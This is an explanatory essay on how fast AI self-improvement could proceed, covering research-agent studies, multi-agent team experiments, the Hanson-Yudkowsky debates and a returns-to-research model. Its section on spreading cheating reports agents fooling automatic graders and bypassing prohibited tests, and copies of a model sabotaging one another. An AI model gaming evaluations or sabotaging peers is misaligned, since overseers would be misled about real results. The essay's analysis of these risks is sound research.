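Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents could do research without a ready-made score. They took one central question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, that were not yet public, so the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training or found them online. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect a change in the character of the data given to a model that makes predictions from tables.

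Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, extra computing power for experiments, and web access. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for the conference. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines and wrote complete papers, and needed human help with only one technical fault, a bug in the scaffold. Their initial hypotheses were also reasonable and resembled the researchers' own early ideas. But they tested these ideas on small datasets that were artificial or hand-picked, and gave up on the most ambitious ideas too soon. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14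 hours, never resumed the search, and spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist.

The agents got plenty of criticism from AI reviewers, and the reviewer built into the scaffold never accepted a draft in some 15 rounds of revision. The AI reviews raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but they listed fatal flaws next to minor ones. The agents treated both much alike, adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have started again. Each agent finished with more than half of its model budget unspent. It's also unclear how good the AI reviewers were, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

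Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold and saw most of the same failures. The agent spent all $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test its preferred solution properly.

Two questions are a small sample, and the graders had already answered them in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the study's core team were known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, which they disclose. The team also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. The results are good evidence about two mid-2026 models, but not about what later models will be able to do. As Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows how much AI progress depends on open-ended questions like these. If most progress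 comes from raising well-defined scores, agents that fail at open-ended questions could still speed it up a great deal.

### The cost of finding out by experiment

A system has to find out by experiment what it doesn't understand. AIDE² went through 100 rounds to get seven improvements, while a system that could tell in advance which changes would work would have needed only seven rounds. The extra tests hardly matter when each one takes five minutes, because 100 tests take about eight hours. But if each test takes a month and they run one after another, seven tests take seven months and 100 take more than eight years.

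Small improvements are especially expensive to find. Testing one version of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent on 60 SWE-bench problems cost about $350. If an agent solves about half of its problems, it takes roughly 200 problems, or about $1,200, to distinguish a ten-point improvement from luck. A one-point improvement takes roughly 20,000 problems, far more than the benchmark contains, and would cost about $117,000. Running the old and new versions on the same problems reduces these numbers, but detecting an improvement half as large still takes four times as many tests. Gains may level off partly because, once a loop has found the large improvements, the remaining ones are too small to distinguish from noise.

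Kirgis and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty when they asked Claude Fable 5 to improve their scaffold using records from pilot runs. The model made sweeping changes based on single examples, and none seemed to fix the main faults. Properly testing a change to that scaffold would take another six-day run. Eighty rounds, as many as the Darwin Gödel Machine had, would take 480 days if run one after another and cost up to $240,000 in model use, not counting the grading of the papers.

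Judging ideas before trying them would save effort, but this is hard even for people. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which reviewers considered a language model's research ideas more novel than those of human researchers. When experts carried out the ideas, the advantage disappeared, and reviewers rated the finished projects based on human ideas higher.

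Even rough predictions help, though. *Rehearse* adds a step to autoresearch in which a judge ranks the proposed changes, using the results of similar past attempts, and only the most promising change goes on to training. The judge doesn't have to explain why a change would work. If the judge raised the share of successful experiments from 7% to 14%, the system would need half as many experiments to get the same number of successes.

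A loop that nobody follows closely can also make later problems harder to fix. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) uses the term "comprehension debt" for the widening gap between the code that exists and the code that people understand. If a fault appears only after hundreds of accepted changes, finding the cause means that someone has to search through all of them or the system has to run more experiments.

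Trial and selection therefore favors a fast takeoff most where tests are quick and the gains are large, as with scaffolds and kernels, and much less where each test means training a large model. A system could run many tests at once if it had enough computers, or test its ideas on small models, as autoresearch does. Trial and selection alone could produce a hard takeoff only if those small, quick tests remained a good guide to what works in far more capable systems.

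## Many minds that each understand a part

A society of minds could improve a design that no single member fully understands. Each member would learn one part well enough to work on it, and the group would fit the parts together. People build cars and computer chips this way, so perhaps AIs could improve themselves this way too. Unlike trial and selection, which can improve a design that nobody understands, this method relies on the members understanding the design between them.

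### Two ideas called a society

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, made the phrase famous with *The Society of Mind* (1986), but he used it to describe a single mind. He argued that a mind consists of many simple processes, which he called agents, none of which is intelligent by itself. When a child stacks blocks, an agent called Builder switches on others called Begin, Add and End, and Add relies on Find, Get and Put. Get can grasp a block but has no information about towers. Builder can't see or grasp anything and only switches on the other agents in the right order.

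If Minsky was right, no part of a mind understands the whole, yet minds still learn. He described two ways they can do so. A mind can add a new manager that makes better use of its existing skills, an idea Minsky credited to his colleague Seymour Papert. One part of a brain can also watch another and interrupt it when it keeps repeating itself, even if the watcher knows nothing about the task. Both ideas suggest that a mind can improve a lot with only component understanding, but we can't infer from them how fast it would improve. They are also hard to apply to a language model, because nobody can find an agent like Minsky's Builder inside it and rewrite that agent.

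The members of a community, such as the engineers in a shipyard, are complete minds. The claim that a community can understand and improve a design too large for any one member could be true even if Minsky was wrong about what goes on inside each engineer's head. This claim also matters more than Minsky's to the argument about takeoff, because developers can make as many copies of an AI as they have computers to run.

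### Hall's argument from the scientific community

Hall, who rejected the bootstrap fallacy, thought that science was the best evidence against it. He wanted to know whether there is a level of ability, which he called universality, at which a learning program can improve itself without limit. His argument has four steps:

1. Every scientist has limits. People are slow to commit things to long-term memory, probably have a limited amount of it, and grow old and die.
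2. Science as a whole doesn't have these limits, and there seems to be no upper bound on what it can learn in the long run. At any given time, the accepted theories restrict what scientists can see, much as habits restrict an individual. But scientists have replaced those theories again and again, even when the new ones contradicted human intuitions about up, down and solid ground.
3. If people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build one that does the work of a whole scientific community.
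4. So human-level intelligence is enough for improvement without limit.

The second step is the weakest, because a few centuries without reaching a ceiling don't show that there isn't one. Scientists have also improved their theories and instruments much more than they have improved themselves. A community of AIs that studied its own members' design could improve its members as well as its theories and instruments, which makes the analogy stronger in one respect. But the argument is only about whether unlimited improvement is possible, so it would hold even if each advance took a century.

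Hall also explained why a community might succeed where a single tireless genius would not. Big advances often come from someone who defies the rest of the field, as Alfred Wegener did with continental drift. A mind that never aged could still get stuck in its ways. A community contains people with different biases, one of which may eventually suit the problem.

Hall concluded from this that a takeoff would be slower than people had imagined. He suspected that the average person falls just short of universality, since research takes an IQ of about 140 and only about 1% of people become scientists or engineers. Self-improvement could therefore compound without limit only once there was a community of AIs at the level of research scientists. He estimated that in 2007 only the world's ten or so largest supercomputers could run a human-level AI, and that each would do the work of roughly one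 person. He also expected the first versions to be incomplete and full of bugs.

Needing a community is a much smaller obstacle now. Developers can run copies of a trained network on as many chips as they can get, and companies with popular models already run many copies at once. So the first AI as good as a research scientist could have thousands of colleagues almost immediately. Hall's own figures also allow for a fast rise later. He expected that ten years after the first human-level AI, machines of the same cost would run it 1,000 times as fast, fast enough to produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. The need for a community therefore seems to delay the start of a takeoff more than it slows one already under way.

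### A million copies and an aircraft carrier

In the 2010 LessWrong discussion of the capacity argument, one commenter imagined a million identical AIs working together to improve their shared design. People can build aircraft carriers too complex for any one person to understand, so the AIs might likewise be able to improve a design that none of them fully understands.

Another commenter replied that the number of AIs doesn't matter, because a single AI can simulate a million AIs and do any job they can do. The first commenter agreed, and said the million AIs were only there to help people picture the idea.

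This reply is right about what is possible, but it leaves out how long the work would take. A single AI can take each engineer's role in turn, which is much the same as improving one component at a time. But if a million AIs could finish perfectly divisible work in a year, one AI of the same speed would need a million years.

Language models already simulate small groups. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought (2026)* argues that models such as DeepSeek-R1 reason well partly because they simulate a debate between voices with different personalities and expertise within one chain of thought. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail (2026)* reports that one agent with a library of skills can come close to the performance of a team of agents with far fewer tokens. The single-agent approach stops working once the library contains too many skills that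 are easy to confuse.

The aircraft carrier is a better comparison for training code and chips than for a trained network, because engineers designed the code and chips in parts too. A million AIs could each study a millionth of the network's weights, but a slice of the weights isn't a part that someone designed, as a ship's boiler is.

### Hanson on social growth

The economist Robin Hanson drew a different lesson from human cooperation. In September 1998, he told Yudkowsky on the Extropians mailing list, a forum about future technology, that "growth is social; it is the whole world economy that is improving together". People know and can do far more than their ancestors of 100,000 years ago, but much of that ability lies in how they organize themselves. Hanson saw no reason to expect an isolated seed AI to do what no isolated person or company had done.

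Yudkowsky answered that evolution had shaped people from outside, whereas a seed AI would be improving itself, which should lead to a very different path. Hanson (1998) replied in *Singularity* that cultures can choose what adults teach the young, and so can change themselves as much as anyone could ask. He added that even the great transitions in history had sped up growth without producing a sudden leap in what people had. The number of Cro-Magnons, for instance, did not rise a hundredfold in a few years. Yudkowsky replied that human intelligence had improved culture but not itself, a distinction he later drew between weak and strong self-improvement.

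Both are partly right. Writing, mathematics and computers have made people much better at research, so culture does increase their ability to make further improvements, even though it has left the brain itself largely unchanged.

Hanson returned to the subject in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, which was later published as a book. He described cycles of tools in which each helps improve the next and the last helps improve the first. Such tools can improve very quickly for a while, but these bursts usually end soon. He asked readers to imagine a company seeking money to develop a set of such tools in private until it could take over the world. Most investors would presumably refuse, and Hanson thought people should be similarly doubtful about an AI that improves itself in isolation.

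How convincing Hanson's argument is depends on how much of its own progress one group can supply. Suppose an AI company makes 1% of the advances it relies on and gets the rest from chipmakers, universities and competitors. If AI triples the company's own output, the total rises by only 2%. If the company makes half of the advances, the total doubles. Growth across society could also be fast if AI tripled everyone's output at once. So Hanson's argument is a better reason to expect a widely shared takeoff than a slow one. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion (2026)* similarly predicts that the next big increase in intelligence will come from societies of AI agents and people rather than from one mind.

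People who expect a hard takeoff answer that copies of an AI would make a much better community than people do. They could run faster, share everything they know, and start work without any training. Raising and educating a scientist takes about 25 years, but copying a trained model takes only as long as transferring a file. Ten thousand copies, each working ten times as fast as a person, would do 100,000 person-years of work each year, provided that the work divides well. A single company could then have a whole economy's worth of specialists and much less reason to rely on others.

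This is a strong answer, but copies share only their weights, which hold what the model learned in training. After that, copies are much like human colleagues in that each has what it finds out in its own record of the conversation or task. The others learn it only if that copy sends them a message or the developers train the model again.

### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned whether AI needs a single system that improves itself in order to advance. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described AI research as a set of separate tasks, such as designing networks, preparing data, training the networks and testing the results. Developers could automate each task with its own AI service. The services would help build better services, including better versions of one another, but none of them would rewrite itself.

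Full self-understanding hardly matters in this picture. The service that prepares data only needs to understand data, and can supply it to the service that designs networks without understanding how that service works. Drexler thought progress could still be fast. He considered automated research the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, and argued that the explosion could happen without any self-improving agent. But dividing the work among services gives people more opportunities to inspect it and intervene, because they can check what passes from one service to the next.

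Someone still has to decide what each service should do and combine the results. If people do this, they will probably become the slowest part of the process. If an AI does it, that AI starts to resemble the single agent that Drexler thought unnecessary, though it would not need to know how every service works.

### What it costs to coordinate

In a group of *n* members, the number of pairs is

n(n − 1) / 2.

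A group of ten has 45 links between its members, and a group of 1,000 has 499,500. If keeping up with each colleague takes one minute a day, each member spends nine minutes a day on it in the group of ten and more than 16 hours in the group of 1,000.

Large organizations avoid most of these links by having managers. If every ten workers report to one manager, every ten managers to a senior manager, and so on, then 1,000 workers need 111 managers and only 1,110 links. But two workers in distant groups have to communicate through several managers, each of whom may leave out something important. A hierarchy like this works best for designs that are nearly decomposable in Simon's sense, where most interactions happen inside a part.

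Some faults lie in how parts fit together, and nobody is responsible for them. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one team's software reported the force of the thrusters in American units, while another's was written for metric ones. Either system would have worked if both teams had used it. A society of AIs could easily make this kind of mistake while improving its own design, since each member would find nothing wrong with its own part.

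### When teams of AI agents beat one agent

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with small teams in 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave each team roughly the same total computing budget as the single agent, so a team couldn't win just by doing more work. They tested four kinds of team: one where the agents worked separately and the system combined their answers, one where they debated, one where they reported to a coordinator, and one where they did both. The table shows how the worst and best kinds of team scored relative to a single agent.

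| Task | Worst kind of team | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Research on the web | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Work at a computer's command line | −19% | +2% |
| Repairing software | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

Over all tasks, the teams did 0.3% worse on average than single agents. Teams did well at financial analysis because one agent could read the news while another read official filings. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and make the object in three turns. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third agent did anything useful.

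Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could solve more than about 45% of the problems alone. This is a rough guide, because their statistical model explained less than 40% of the variation in results. If the pattern holds, teams will help less with any given task as models improve. But a self-improving AI would mostly work on problems it can't yet solve, where there is more to gain.

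Adding more agents doesn't always help either. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems (2026)* reports that accuracy rose to a peak and then fell as teams grew. It fell steeply on reasoning problems and more gently on questions that mostly required knowledge. But teams of the smallest models got worse with each added agent.

Teams seem to compare better with single agents when they can spend more. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rebuild 200 programs, given only the documentation and a working copy whose code they couldn't read. In the teams, a lead agent divided up the work and combined the results. Teams built from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than a single agent but cost three to seven times as much, so we can't tell from this comparison how well one agent could have done with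 the same money.

The teams also took 1.4 to 3.8 times as long to finish, even though their members could work at the same time. The argument that many copies of an AI could produce a fast takeoff depends on dividing up the work to save time, and here it didn't. The experiment was designed mainly to raise scores, so better-organized teams might be quicker.

Extra agents helped most before anyone wrote any code, when each could explore a different aspect of how the program behaved. Adding more explorers kept raising the score, but adding agents to write or check code stopped helping after about four. More writers split the code into more files, which the lead agent then had to fit together. Exploring also took less skill. A strong lead agent with cheap models as explorers got nearly half the improvement of an all-strong team for about 14% of the extra cost.

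This suggests that a society of AIs would speed up the search for ideas and information more than the work of combining them. But the pattern depends on the task. On another benchmark, which gave the agents a skeleton of the program to fill in, extra agents writing code were more useful.

### How well copies share what they know

In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well copies of a model pool information. They used 32 puzzles that one agent can usually solve if it has all the facts, gave each of two copies half of the facts, and let them exchange messages. Pairs generally did worse than a single agent with all the facts. Success rates fell by about half for the weakest of the 11 models, and by less for stronger ones.

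The copies could usually solve the puzzles, but they communicated badly. They invented facts, didn't ask for what they were missing, didn't combine the two sets of facts, or accepted their partner's answer without checking it. Warning the copies about these mistakes recovered a substantial part of the loss, so at least some of it should be easy to fix.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a harder version of this test. Four copies of a model had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favored the wrong option, but each copy also knew something the others didn't that favored the right one. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 were right about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models were right 17 to 36% of the time. People have the same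 trouble in experiments like this, because they tend to discuss what everyone already knows.

Anthropic also had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game together for 12 hours. With two of the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, much of the agents' work conflicted, and a much smaller share of it ended up in the game when the groups were larger. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had fewer conflicts, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and got most of its changes accepted. All the models made bad games, but the newest model's results suggest that copies can learn to cooperate better.

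Identical copies of a model don't always cooperate. In another of Anthropic's tests, three copies each had instructions to translate the same program into a different language, and none knew about the others at first. They soon began to sabotage one another's work. Copies of Mythos 5 agreed on a truce in 98% of runs, but in most runs with the oldest models, the conflict ended by force or didn't end.

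### Blind spots that copies share

Suppose each reviewer of a design has a 20% chance of missing a certain fault. If five reviewers work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If the reviewers are copies that always miss the same faults, the chance is still 20%, and adding a thousand more copies doesn't change that. Real copies are somewhere in between, because randomness and differences in what they have read lead them to different answers.

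Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argues that this lack of variety is a basic problem for recursive self-improvement. Today's AI agents share the same training, but a loop needs varied input to keep improving. Salvaggio compares a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound breaks down into noise. As evidence, he cites the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues in which agents kept refining poor research when they should have started again.

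Other experiments support Salvaggio's claim about how alike copies are. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time on an early version of the game project, 18 of them named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". When the company asked a swarm of agents to each create something impressive, more than half built one of the same two kinds of program, even though they could discuss their plans. This weakens Hall's argument, because his scientific community avoids getting stuck only if its members have different biases, and ten thousand copies of one scientist would have much the same ones.

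But developers can add variety by using models from different companies, or by giving copies different information or approaches. Each copy's experience also makes it somewhat different from the rest. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 software projects, with a shared forum where they could coordinate. The agents made their own tools and specialized in different kinds of flaw. They found 266 flaws, while agents that worked separately found 21, though the coordinating group used about four times as many tokens and could search more widely. In the code that both groups searched, they found about the same number of flaws per token. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, which shows that the same model can find very different things when it works in a different way.

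Experiments also provide new information. If all the copies expect a training method to work and it fails, they all learn something. So Salvaggio's objection applies mainly to loops that receive little outside information, and less to research that keeps testing ideas. It also applies more strongly to research on open-ended questions, where someone has to think of the right experiment first.

### Cheating that spreads

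Sharing information quickly is an advantage only if the information is good. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, describes a simulation in which Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 mathematical problems. In just under an hour, the group correctly solved 37 of them. One agent then discovered a way to fool the automatic grader. The trick spread through the group's shared library and later through direct messages, and within 27 minutes the agents had received credit for the other 34 problems without solving them. Some agents held back at first but used the trick too as their rivals' scores rose.

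Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this kind of spread in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem on which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would always fail. The instructions prohibited getting around the tests and required agents to report the problem if they couldn't finish. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

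Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat may look like permission, and agents often mentioned the acceptance when they explained their choice. Vaid's other explanation is that any cheat, accepted or not, gives agents who see it a method that works when every honest attempt has failed.

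Vaid also put agents into networks of 256, let each agent see the work of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The overall cheating rate rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds, but stayed at 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted a cheat.

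These results probably overstate how often cheating would spread in practice, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every problem had a test that no honest agent could pass. The cheating didn't last in the networks, where no agent cheated on the next problem. It also varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

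Even so, the experiments show how a society of AIs could go wrong while improving itself. When one agent finds a way to fool its evaluator, the trick can spread to every other agent before anyone notices, instead of spoiling only one line of work. In DeepMind's simulation, a person who looked only at the score would have thought the group had solved nearly twice as many problems as it had. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it has passed tests that the agents can't see.

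## How fast improvement runs when understanding is partial

AI systems can improve their own design without fully understanding it by working on one part at a time, testing changes, or dividing up the work, but these methods could all be slow. People who expect a slow takeoff often argue that a design gets harder to understand as it improves, so each advance takes more work than the last. If the work required grows faster than the AI's ability to do it, progress will slow even as the AI becomes more capable.

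### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves called this the "complexity brake" in a 2011 article for MIT Technology Review. They observe that the more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need to describe it and the more complicated their theories become (quoted in the blog post *The Complexity Brake*). Allen and Greaves expected this to slow brain research especially, because evolution has shaped each of the brain's structures for a particular job, whereas a computer has billions of identical transistors.

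AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes Allen's argument against the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity by 2045. In Allen's account, the software for human-level AI could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating brains, or from building an equivalent from scratch. Allen thought scientists were unlikely to understand the brain well enough by 2045. That may be right, but developers of language models built something from scratch without having to understand the brain.

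Kurzweil replied that the brain's design must be much simpler than Allen supposed. The genome contains that design and, by his estimate, compresses to about 50 million bytes, which is too little to describe each of the brain's trillions of connections separately. Much of the brain must therefore repeat the same patterns. This is a good argument that the design is short, but a short design can produce something very hard to understand. A few megabytes of training code can produce terabytes of weights that nobody can explain. Engineers can still improve the code, but they often have to train a model to find out whether a change helped. So complexity probably slows AI progress mainly by requiring more experiments.

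In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) revived the complexity brake for language models. Lambert agrees that AI tools are making AI research much easier, but doubts that they will set off an explosion. An explosion would require a loop that AIs can keep running, in which each gain leads to a larger one and efficiency doesn't fall. Lambert expects friction to undermine all three conditions, so that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

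Improvement is slowed partly because building a good model takes more than raising one score. AI agents can already make a small model better at predicting text, but the best researchers make many ideas work together. In post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, Lambert attributes over 90% of the difficulty to the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially when the gains must not damage the model's other abilities. Lambert also quotes the observation that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. This is weaker evidence because a patent count gives major inventions such as the transistor the same weight as minor ones.

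This kind of friction makes each advance take more effort. But better AIs also supply more effort, so progress slows only if the effort required grows faster than the effort supplied.

### Flatline or blow up

In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a post from 1 December 2008, Yudkowsky argued that a process that is good at developing other processes should either stall or improve explosively ("FOOM") when applied to itself. He thought a soft takeoff was very unlikely because it would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns, which he compared to flying through a narrow keyhole.

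A commenter called this the most important and controversial claim in the post, and found it convincing only if nothing held the process back as it sped up. People who keep working on the same problem, such as making faster chips, seem to need exponentially growing resources just to maintain steady progress. Yudkowsky asked for an example of something other than diminishing returns that would slow the process, and why the AI wouldn't simply get rid of it. He thought an AI wouldn't have to put up with the bureaucracy that slows human economies. That is a reasonable answer about bureaucracy, but an AI can't so easily get rid of a chip shortage or a training run that takes three months.

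In *Hard takeoff*, another post from the debate, Yudkowsky wrote that no mathematics could predict the course of a hard takeoff, because recursion would amplify every small bump along the way. A reader objected that he then had no basis for calling a soft takeoff unlikely. Yudkowsky answered that predicting an asteroid's exact path is a different problem from estimating the size of the gap it must pass through to hit Earth. That distinction is fair, but estimating how likely a soft takeoff is still takes a calculation.

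### Deep insights and small pieces of knowledge

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what makes a mind capable. Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights might account for most of it, since fairly small changes to the brain seem to separate people from chimpanzees. If so, a project that found them could quickly pull far ahead of everyone else.

Hanson expected progress to build up from many inventions, each a starting point for others. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates his view with gears, which led to the steam engine and then to the railroad. Hanson also defended Cyc, Lenat's long project to give a computer common sense by having people enter facts by hand. He thought a mind needs many pieces of knowledge more than it needs a clever design. If he was right, no single discovery would make an enormous difference.

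The history of language models partly supports both of them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* discusses experiments in which two changes accounted for most of the efficiency gained since LSTMs, an older kind of network. One was the switch to the transformer, the basic design of today's language models. The other was a better balance between a model's size and the amount of training text. This fits Yudkowsky's view, except that the benefits arrived gradually. In a small training run, a modern transformer needed about a sixth as much computing as an LSTM to reach the same result. In a run 30 times as large, it needed only 1/26 as much as an LSTM. So developers had to build bigger computers before they could get the full benefit of the transformer.

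Epoch AI also thinks that much of the recent progress has come from better training data, which is closer to Hanson's view that improvement comes from accumulating many pieces of knowledge. Researchers haven't settled how much each explanation accounts for.

### Returns on reinvested thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to turn the disagreement into a question about investment. If an AI uses its intelligence to get a better design or more computing power, how much more intelligence does it gain? He called this the return on cognitive reinvestment and illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942.

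When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. If each split leads on average to more than one further split, the reaction grows by itself. Fermi calculated that this would happen once his team's pile of uranium and graphite was between 56 and 57 layers high. The average number of further splits, known as *k*, reached 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down.

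Yudkowsky offered the reactor as an illustration, not as evidence that AI would behave like uranium. It shows that speed depends on the delay between steps as well as the size of the gain. About 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, and the reaction depended on them to keep growing. With the same *k* but no late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast. The reactor also shows the value of understanding, because Fermi could tell in advance when the reaction would start to grow, while someone who only stacked bricks and watched the readings could not. Yudkowsky thought people know far too little about thinking to make a similar calculation for AI.

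He sketched three outcomes:

- In an "intelligence fizzle", good ideas soon run out. Millions of AIs as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann achieve only a little more than one, and may not be worth building.
- In an "intelligence combustion", AIs gradually do more of the world's work and speed up its growth. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who hadn't confirmed it.
- In an "intelligence explosion", an AI quickly reinvests its gains in better software and more hardware, without waiting for new chip factories.

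Yudkowsky based his argument for an intelligence explosion partly on human evolution. It did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so greater intelligence didn't seem to require exponentially more selection. He admitted that this argument was greatly oversimplified. The evidence also concerns the returns to natural selection, which may differ greatly from the returns to research.

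The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*. He wrote that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at improving AI, someone will build one that is only fairly good at it. People will use the weaker AI to improve AI, so progress will already be fast when the stronger one arrives. He didn't think the gap between chimpanzees and people was much evidence of a sudden jump, because evolution hadn't been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology.

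Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, so even his slow takeoff would be much faster than any past growth in world output.

AI research could speed up before the rest of the economy does. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes narrow abilities, which help improve AI, from broad ones, which raise economic output. AIs might become much better at optimizing training code, for example, while making little progress on work whose results are hard to check. Progress in AI research could then be gradual, as Christiano expected, but the takeoff could still fail his test.

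### How returns determine speed

We can make Yudkowsky's question exact by asking how much harder each improvement is than the last. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) connects this to a number that economists call the returns to research, *r*. This is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort (all the research done so far) doubles. Software quality has doubled when the software needs half as much computing to do the same thing.

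Suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If the software becomes twice as good, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so the research effort per month is proportional to software quality. The time for each doubling then follows in four steps:

1. To double software quality, the AIs must multiply cumulative effort by 2^(1/r).
2. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the previous one.
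3. But the AIs now supply effort twice as fast as they did during the previous doubling.
4. So each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the results are:

| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 3.3 years |
| 1.1 | 11.3 months | 10.6 months | 7.7 years |
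| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.9 | 13 months | 14 months | 14.5 years |
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | 1,023 years |

Yudkowsky was right that steady exponential growth requires the returns, *r*, to equal exactly 1. But a slow takeoff doesn't. For any *r* between 0.9 and 1.1, software takes between about 8 and 15 years to double ten times, becoming about 1,000 times as good, and that is a slow takeoff by most definitions. When *r* is 0.5, software quality grows linearly rather than flatlining, reaching 2 after one year, 4 after three and 8 after seven.

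This is one way to interpret Lambert's prediction of roughly linear progress, though whether progress looks linear depends on how we measure it. The philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of chess in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Chess programs' ratings have risen roughly linearly in Elo, the usual rating system. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially.

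If *r* is 2, the first doubling takes a year, but the last four of the ten take less than four months altogether. The model also implies that software becomes infinitely good after about 41 months, which is impossible. Ord points out that each round of improvement takes some time, and that growth can't become infinite unless this time shrinks rapidly toward zero. This rules out infinite growth but not a hard takeoff. If each generation takes three months and is ten times as good as the last, software improves 10,000-fold in a year.

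*r* is also unlikely to stay constant. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AIs rapidly improve whatever they are good at, then have to wait for progress on something else. Some components also have low ceilings. The LessWrong post *Why AI may not foom* notes that a program that is already 25% efficient can double its efficiency only twice. Self-improvement could therefore speed up for a year or two before it levels off. The size of a spurt depends on how far below the ceiling it starts.

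### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how much software has improved with how much research went into it. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses an earlier estimate of about 1.25 for several kinds of software, including computer chess. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. But in two of the three fields, the range of likely values extended below 1, to as low as 0.4.

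Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, work out what these estimates would imply. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, about how fast software already improves with people doing much of the research. Using Ho and Whitfill's averages and assuming no other bottlenecks, they find that AI progress would reach ten times today's pace after about a year and a half.

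This calculation relies on data implying that doubling the number of researchers working at once increases their combined output about 2.6 times. This is unusual, because larger groups tend to duplicate some of their work. If their output only doubles and *r* stays the same, the tenfold speedup takes about 23 months. So the assumption about researchers' output matters much less than whether *r* is above 1.

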